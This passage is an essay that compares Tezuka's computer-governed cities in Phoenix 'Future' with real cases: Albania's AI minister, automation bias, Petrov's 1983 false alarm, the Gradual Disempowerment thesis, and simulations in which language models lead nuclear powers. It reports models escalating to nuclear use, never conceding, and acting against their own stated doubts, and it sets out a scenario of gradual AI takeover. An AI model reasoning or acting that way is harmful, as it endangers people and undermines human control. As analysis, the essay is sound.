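A computer also governs a future city in *Fireball*, a 50-page manga that Katsuhiro Otomo published in January 1979, before he became famous for *Akira*. The computer, ATOM, rules in secret, while a ruthless woman known as the director appears to be in charge. ATOM calls her "Mama". A group of freedom fighters tries to expose ATOM's rule. One of them has an elder brother with psychic powers who serves in the director's riot police. The director recruits him for an experiment that strips away much of his body and connects his brain to ATOM. When guards shoot the younger brother, the elder wakes and destroys everything around him with heat.

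People in Yamato know that a computer rules them and mostly accept it, while the citizens in Otomo's story do not know, and those who find out fight back. In Otomo's story, readers can also blame a human, the director, who runs the police and the experiment. No human in "Future" has comparable power, and Rock is only a senior official who has to follow orders himself.

Otomo named the computer in tribute to Tezuka's robot Atom, the hero known abroad as Astro Boy. The joke is dark, because a friendly robot's name now belongs to a hidden ruler. But a tribute to *Astro Boy* does not show that Otomo had "Future" in mind, and an artist in 1979 could have found governing computers in many other places. Otomo grew tired of the story after about twenty pages and ended it in a hurry. He later said that *Akira* grew out of his frustration.

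### What readers and scholars noticed

Many readers remember the chapter for the death and return of life and hardly mention the computers. Anime News Network describes the couple fleeing while civilisation collapses around them. Flickside, a small review site, focuses on Masato watching the world decay, rise and die again. These accounts fit the view that civilisation as a whole is to blame, but they are weak evidence for it, because a short synopsis must leave things out and the computers feature only in the first half.

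Badman, who pays the computers more attention than anyone else, wrote about the chapter the morning after the last episode of *Battlestar Galactica*, an American television series about a war between humans and the machines they created. He found clear similarities, and a reader who had just finished the series would naturally notice the machines. Badman finds Tezuka's other stories hard to settle because Tezuka seldom gives easy answers to the questions he raises, and Tezuka may have left more than one answer open here for the same reason.

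Japanese scholarship on Tezuka and AI mostly concerns his robots. Tanioka (2023), in *共同参画社会の先駆者* ("A Pioneer of the Participatory Society"), lists robots and AI first among the present-day problems that Tezuka took up half a century ago. Tanioka believes the Japanese have fewer negative feelings about the word "robot" than any other people, and gives Tezuka part of the credit for teaching them that robots are friends. The essay does not discuss "Future", in which a machine has people killed.

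Tanioka sees Tezuka's general outlook as combining Shinto respect for spirits in nature with Buddhist rebirth and a Christian belief in forgiveness. On this view, people are weak but can improve, and others should forgive them if they try. Tanioka admits that this is a personal inference. The view fits well with the Phoenix's hope for the next humans but rather badly with its call for the extinction of the present ones.

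Tanioka also quotes a 1989 collection of Tezuka's talks and articles, in which Tezuka says that scientific progress was supposed to make people happy but has become a villain that hurts the Earth. Tanioka concludes that Tezuka wanted science to develop in ways that serve human happiness. If that is right, people remain responsible for how science develops, and a city that lets its computer decide this has given up its most important responsibility.

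In *「人工知能」と「人間」が共存する社会* ("A Society Where 'Artificial Intelligence' and 'Humans' Coexist"), a paper on AI in manga submitted in November 2016, Ueda and Kimura distinguish machines that serve as tools for one task from machines that learn and act for themselves. They place Astro Boy and the robot cat Doraemon in the second group, and believe both characters greatly influenced robotics. They compare five manga in detail, including a later spin-off of *Astro Boy* but not *Phoenix*.

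One of the five, Miyazaki Hayao's *Nausicaä of the Valley of the Wind*, does contain a machine with political authority. Ueda and Kimura describe its giant warrior Ohma as a decision-making AI, an arbiter that people built to resolve situations they could not handle. "Future" has no such arbiter when Hallelujah quarrels with Lengud's computer. Miyazaki's warrior is not a reassuring model, though, because its makers had also handed the hardest judgements to a machine.

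Ueda and Kimura also quote Asō Tarō, then Japan's finance minister, who was asked at an Asian Development Bank meeting in May 2016 whether robots would take people's jobs. He answered that the Japanese do not fear that robots will use humans, and he credited manga for this, naming Astro Boy and Doraemon, who help people in trouble. Tezuka created Astro Boy, but he also drew a city that takes orders from a computer.

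Scholars may have overlooked Hallelujah partly because it has no human shape. In *近現代日本の大衆文化における「ロボット」の表現研究*, a Nagoya University doctoral thesis on Japanese popular culture, 孫 (2021) traces robots from *R.U.R.* to *Astro Boy* and concentrates on their bodies. That approach suits Robita much better than Hallelujah, a computer the size of a building.

### Evidence of influence

A search of the Japanese web found no AI researcher or policy text that names "Future" as an influence, though English-language research papers or news reports may contain an example. Asō, a politician, cited Tezuka in a discussion of automation, and Ueda and Kimura credit *Astro Boy* with shaping robotics, but none of them mentions "Future".

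AI researchers have also used Tezuka's manga as a model to learn from. Keio University (2020) describes TEZUKA2020, a project that began in autumn 2019 with the slogan of bringing Tezuka back through AI to make a new manga. It aimed to have people and AI work together on a comic he might have drawn if he were still alive. The project is not evidence that his warning about Hallelujah influenced anyone who builds or regulates such systems.

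## How the story compares with real delegation in government and nuclear command

Nobody is known to have designed a government or a weapons system with "Future" in mind, and no country lets a computer make its laws or start its wars, but parts of the story have real counterparts. Albania has given software a cabinet title, and language models have played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in experiments. The comparison supports Tezuka's portrayal of people obeying computers, but it suggests that the computers' certainty matters less than it first seems.

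### Albania's software minister

On 11 September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included a computer program called Diella. According to Reuters' *Albania names AI bot as minister to oversee procurement, fight corruption* (2025), Diella would manage and award all government contracts with private companies. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, and appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress. Rama argued that software takes no bribes, and the German broadcaster DW quotes his promise that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible".

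How much political judgement this delegates depends on the rules for each contract. Picking the cheapest qualified bidder may only require applying the law, but weighing a low price against the risk that a builder will never finish a school requires judgement.

Diella has no formal power to make decisions. On 15 September, President Bajram Begaj approved a cabinet of sixteen people that did not include Diella. According to DW, Article 2 of the decree made Rama responsible for the "virtual minister", which has no legal existence of its own. Kayser-Bril's article for the research group AlgorithmWatch, *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, dates the decree to 19 September but agrees that Diella was not really part of the government. Diella's speech to parliament on 18 September also described a modest role, with the line that it was "not here to replace people" (Fortune, 2025).

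A year later, EFE's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegation concerns people at the agency, not the software. Rama was still defending the project at the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026. *Rama* (2026), a report in the Kosovo newspaper Zëri, says he told the assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. That aim is less specific than awarding every tender, and it is unconfirmed whether Diella has ever awarded one on its own.

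Rama claimed that his machine was incorruptible, while Hallelujah's servants claim that theirs cannot be wrong. A program that cannot be bribed can still choose a bad builder, and whoever writes its instructions or supplies its data can make it favour a friend. Kayser-Bril fears corruption on a new scale for this reason. No account of Tezuka's chapter mentions anyone who maintains Hallelujah or profits from its orders, so the computer seems to rule by itself. The Albanian case makes that look like the least realistic thing about the computer. The Albanian decree also names a person who must answer for the machine, and Yamato apparently has no such person.

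### A Japanese party's AI leader

In the same month, a small Japanese party called Path to Rebirth announced that an AI would lead it. Shinji Ishimaru, a former mayor of a small city, had founded the party that January and stepped down as leader after disappointing election results. Koki Okumura, a 25-year-old doctoral student in AI research, won the contest to succeed him, then told reporters that the AI would be the real leader and that he was its assistant. *AI have a dream?*, a CNN report by Lau and Asada, describes the planned leader as a chatbot penguin.

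Okumura planned a narrow role for the AI penguin. The Turkish broadcaster TRT World reports that it would decide matters such as how to share the party's resources among members, but would not dictate their political activities. He had not yet decided when or how to put it into use. He would remain the party's formal head because the legal representative "must be a natural person", as The Blaze quotes him saying. It is unconfirmed whether the party ever put the AI in place.

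Beyond his plan, Okumura expected an AI to take over all the party's decisions eventually, and he thought it could achieve things with greater precision than humans. The electronic brain once had a similar reputation. But an AI can be precise only if there is a right answer, and the right way to divide campaign money depends on what a party wants to achieve. Path to Rebirth had no policy platform, so its AI would have had to supply an aim or work without a stated one. Either way, it would have influenced the party's politics by deciding which candidates could afford to campaign.

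The mayor of Yamato and Okumura both hold a title alongside a machine, but Okumura has the legal power to overrule his machine, while the mayor can only plead with Rock. Party members who dislike the penguin's decisions can also leave, whereas Masato had to flee to a poisoned surface. Still, Okumura's plan is a believable start to the history that Tezuka skipped. An enthusiast wants to give up power, and the only obstacle is a legal requirement for a human signature, which could become a formality if the human always signed.

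### Why people accept a machine's answer

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's answer over one's own evidence "automation bias". Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). In a simple flight simulator, 80 students tracked a target, watched gauges and responded when a reading required it. Half had only the gauges. The other half also had a computer aid that told them when to act. The researchers told this group that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

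The aid then failed to alert students on six occasions when a gauge showed that something needed attention. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, and students with it to 59%. On six other occasions the aid recommended an action that the gauges showed to be wrong, and the students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

The students could have checked the aid against the gauges at any moment, but they stopped looking because the aid was nearly always right and checking felt unnecessary. Related experiments found the same kind of errors among professional pilots, not only among students who had little to lose in a laboratory and could save effort by trusting the aid.

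The students deferred to a machine they knew could fail, which makes the obedience in Yamato easier to believe. A governing computer would not need a doctrine of infallibility to get most of its orders carried out. The patrolmen who hunted Moopies without asking whether the order was right behaved much as the students did.

Rock at the railway is different because he has looked at his own evidence and knows what he wants, but obeys anyway. He is closer to the volunteers in Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 people went on giving what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to, and many were visibly distressed. Better information would help the students but not Rock, who needs somebody with the standing to tell him he may refuse.

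### Losing control without a decision

The chapter never shows how people handed over power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how this could happen without any single moment of handover. They start from the premise that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them. A state depends on its citizens' taxes and on soldiers who will follow orders, and a company depends on workers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to use it, and one that refuses may lose to a competitor that uses it. As organisations need people less, they have less reason to consider their wishes.

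The losses then reinforce each other. People without wages have less influence over what companies make, and a state that no longer relies on their taxes can ignore them more safely. Kulveit and colleagues argue that present trends and incentives could be enough for this to end in an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile machine. A critic of the argument summarises the political outcome as an effective bureaucracy run by AI in which citizens no longer take part.

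Yamato fits that description in several respects. Its people live in some comfort, they still have a mayor, and nobody remembers choosing the arrangement. But Hallelujah depends on people more than the theory suggests. It sends Rock after Tamami, and Rock sends a patrolman. If the patrolmen stopped work, the ban on Moopies would presumably collapse. They therefore have the kind of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose, but belief keeps them from using it.

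In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a reply from the sociology of technology, Jedlička (2026) objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* contains only feedback that makes matters worse, and none that slows them down. Societies notice what is happening to them and respond. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly for rules on the use of AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the machine-breakers were. Jedlička also points out that the United States, the European Union and China have different institutions and are adopting AI at different speeds, so a single worldwide outcome is unlikely.

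The historical examples are weaker than they look. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and Britain went on to mechanise. Resistance can make disempowerment more violent without preventing it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, but according to Jedlička they assume that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. That assumption also needs evidence. The point about different countries is harder to answer, because if one state kept people in charge, people elsewhere could compare their own government with it and possibly move there.

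Tezuka removes that possibility by giving all five cities a governing computer, but his account of resistance fits Jedlička's reply fairly well. The social mechanisms in the reply include attachment and reactance, the urge to resist losing a freedom. Masato shows both when he refuses to kill Tamami. Jedlička expects such feelings to produce organised movements, and Masato never joins or starts one. His escape still causes an uproar that ends the computers' rule, so Yamato ends in a conflict that saves no one, while the society in *Gradual Disempowerment* declines more quietly.

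### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the shift at an early-warning centre south of Moscow. The satellite-based system soon reported four more launches and rated the warning as highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were very bad. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

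Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, though in later interviews he put the odds at about even. He reasoned that an American attack would probably begin with hundreds of missiles, not five. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the satellites' sensors.

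Petrov's doubt worked because it rested on evidence that the computer did not use. The computer was built to detect launches and did not assess how a sensible enemy would start a war. Petrov knew something about this and was willing to weigh it against the reading on the screen. He also did not need to be close to certain. In the payoff example of the two computers, a small doubt about the rival was enough to make yielding the better choice, and Petrov's doubt was about fifty times as large.

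Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had passed the warning on as genuine, senior officers and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide whether to launch, and they might have held back because ground radar showed no missiles. So he can't be said to have prevented a nuclear war alone, but he certainly kept a false report from reaching frightened people with very little time. His superiors did not reward him, and they reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook.

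In Yamato, the mayor has doubts but Rock has the authority. Petrov had some doubt and some authority, and he could telephone people who would listen. Nothing known about the chapter rules out a similar officer in the city, but a government that treats disagreement with the computer as a mistake would be unlikely to put one on duty. The Soviet Union was hardly a free society, but it still left more room for one officer's scepticism than Hallelujah's city appears to.

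### Promises of human control

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, with no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. It concerned the final decision, which a computer can still strongly influence by detecting missiles or recommending a response, even when a person makes it.

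A year later, most of the world's governments backed a broader measure. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution dated 1 December, covers the whole system of command, control and communications for nuclear weapons. It calls for human control and oversight of these systems until countries have eliminated the weapons, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions.

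The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls this resolution the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command. It reports that experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" such systems and lead to a hasty launch. But Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States and China had both endorsed human control in Lima, but neither voted for the resolution. Assembly resolutions of this kind are not legally binding.

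On 4 December 2026, WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reported that 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons had called on all nuclear-armed countries to keep their weapons under human control.

These countries are in roughly the same position as the three cities with no known stake in the quarrel between Yamato and Lengud. They would suffer in a war they did not start, and they cannot overrule the states that might start it. They have at least said so publicly, which the three cities are not known to have done. Neither group can arbitrate, because the powers with the weapons have not agreed to accept a ruling.

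Even a binding rule might not have saved Yamato. If Hallelujah ordered people to fire the city's weapons, an inspector could have reported that the weapons were under human control because people fired them. The students with the faulty aid controlled their simulator in the same sense.

### Language models as nuclear leaders

Researchers have begun to test how present-day AI behaves in Hallelujah's position. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated a world of eight nations, all played by copies of the same language model. Each day for fourteen days, the copies chose from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began without conflict, and ran each combination ten times.

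The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored each level for escalation as 2ˣ − 4, where *x* runs from 1 to 6. A peaceful gesture scores −2, a violent act short of nuclear war 28 and a nuclear attack 60. Every model escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant move towards peace. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat used them in at most about 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training used them in about 7% of its actions, and one of its stated reasons was "We have it! Let's use it."

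Rivera and colleagues found sudden jumps in escalation that they could not predict, even in the scenario without an initial conflict. Badman complained that Tezuka's computers follow a crazy logic of their own. That is still a fair criticism of the storytelling, but these findings make a machine that starts a war for no intelligible reason more plausible.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied newer models in a contest much closer to the quarrel in the chapter. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

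On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The two sides moved at the same time. They chose from a ladder of 30 options, described in words, that ran from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an attack on the enemy's cities. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Payne also gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of accidentally going one to three steps further than the model chose, and the opponent could not tell that the extra escalation was accidental.

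Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which whoever held more territory won. The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level, counting a game against itself as two appearances. The wins exclude games a model played against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached full nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
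|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. Full nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a slightly less extreme choice.

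The ladder included eight concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model chose any of them in 21 games. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times, or in 6.9% of choices. After a nuclear threat or attack, opponents reduced their own level of violence only 25% of the time.

Payne suggests that the models may have believed any concession would ruin their reputation. Claude, playing against itself, wrote that if it backed down "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", and launched several nuclear strikes. The same reasoning about prestige could have led Hallelujah to risk its city.

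But the rules encouraged the models to stand firm. Escalation gained territory, and a side could even win by launching a nuclear attack. The models were told in several scenarios that weakness would bring disaster, and in one that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. In the payoff example, war is a hundred times worse for each computer than yielding, so a player who expects that loss has a much better reason to stop. Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting cued the models' behavior, by pointing out that three models behaved in three different ways in the same setting. This is a fair answer about the setting, but all three models still had the same incentive to stand firm.

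The models' stated doubts are harder to reconcile with the explanation that certainty caused Tezuka's war, because the models did not present themselves as infallible. In one game Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", and in the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 often described its own errors accurately and then repeated them. Unlike Petrov's doubt, the models' doubts often did not change their actions. Rock has the same weakness, since he is furious with the computer but obeys it anyway. An admission from Hallelujah that it might be wrong would have made the five cities safer only if it had affected the computer's choice.

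Deadlines mattered as well. Without one, GPT-5.2 played cautiously and lost every game against the other models. Two copies of it once played each other for 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. Just before GPT-5.2 struck, Gemini predicted that it would continue to show restraint, based on its record. The people of Yamato may have trusted their computer for a similar reason. They would have seen how it behaved during generations of peace, but learned little about what it would do in a new kind of crisis.

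Accidents could also explain how the quarrel turns into war, a step Tezuka leaves out. They happened in 86% of the games, and a side that saw its opponent go further than announced had to guess whether the opponent meant to. An infallible computer would have one difficulty here, because it could hardly tell its rival that it had made a mistake.

These experiments do not show how often a deployed system would recommend a nuclear strike, because their percentages depend on the particular rules and prompts used. Rivera and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and warn that changes in wording can alter the results. Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced all three that he tested. A military system might use a different model with further training, receive data from real sensors and report to officers who could reject its advice.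 A simulation without those officers cannot measure whether they would. Payne also says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The experiments do undermine the assumption that an AI will back down if left to itself.

### Whether machines in contact quarrel or combine

In *Colossus* the American and Soviet computers combine almost as soon as they can talk, while Tezuka's go to war. In the simulations, having the same model play every side did not prevent rivalry. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons against each other by the fourth turn, and Rivera's nations built up their armies although one model was playing all of them. Even the two cautious copies of GPT-5.2 in Payne's experiment remained rivals, and one slowly lost territory to the other. In all these cases the researchers had given the copies separate countries to lead rather than a shared task, so the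 results do not show whether machines would combine as they do in *Colossus*.

This evidence is thin, but it suggests that even identical machines can fight when somebody has made them rivals. Hallelujah and Lengud's computer each govern a separate city and share no known task, so the war Tezuka depicts is more plausible than a merger, even though he never explains what they quarrelled about.
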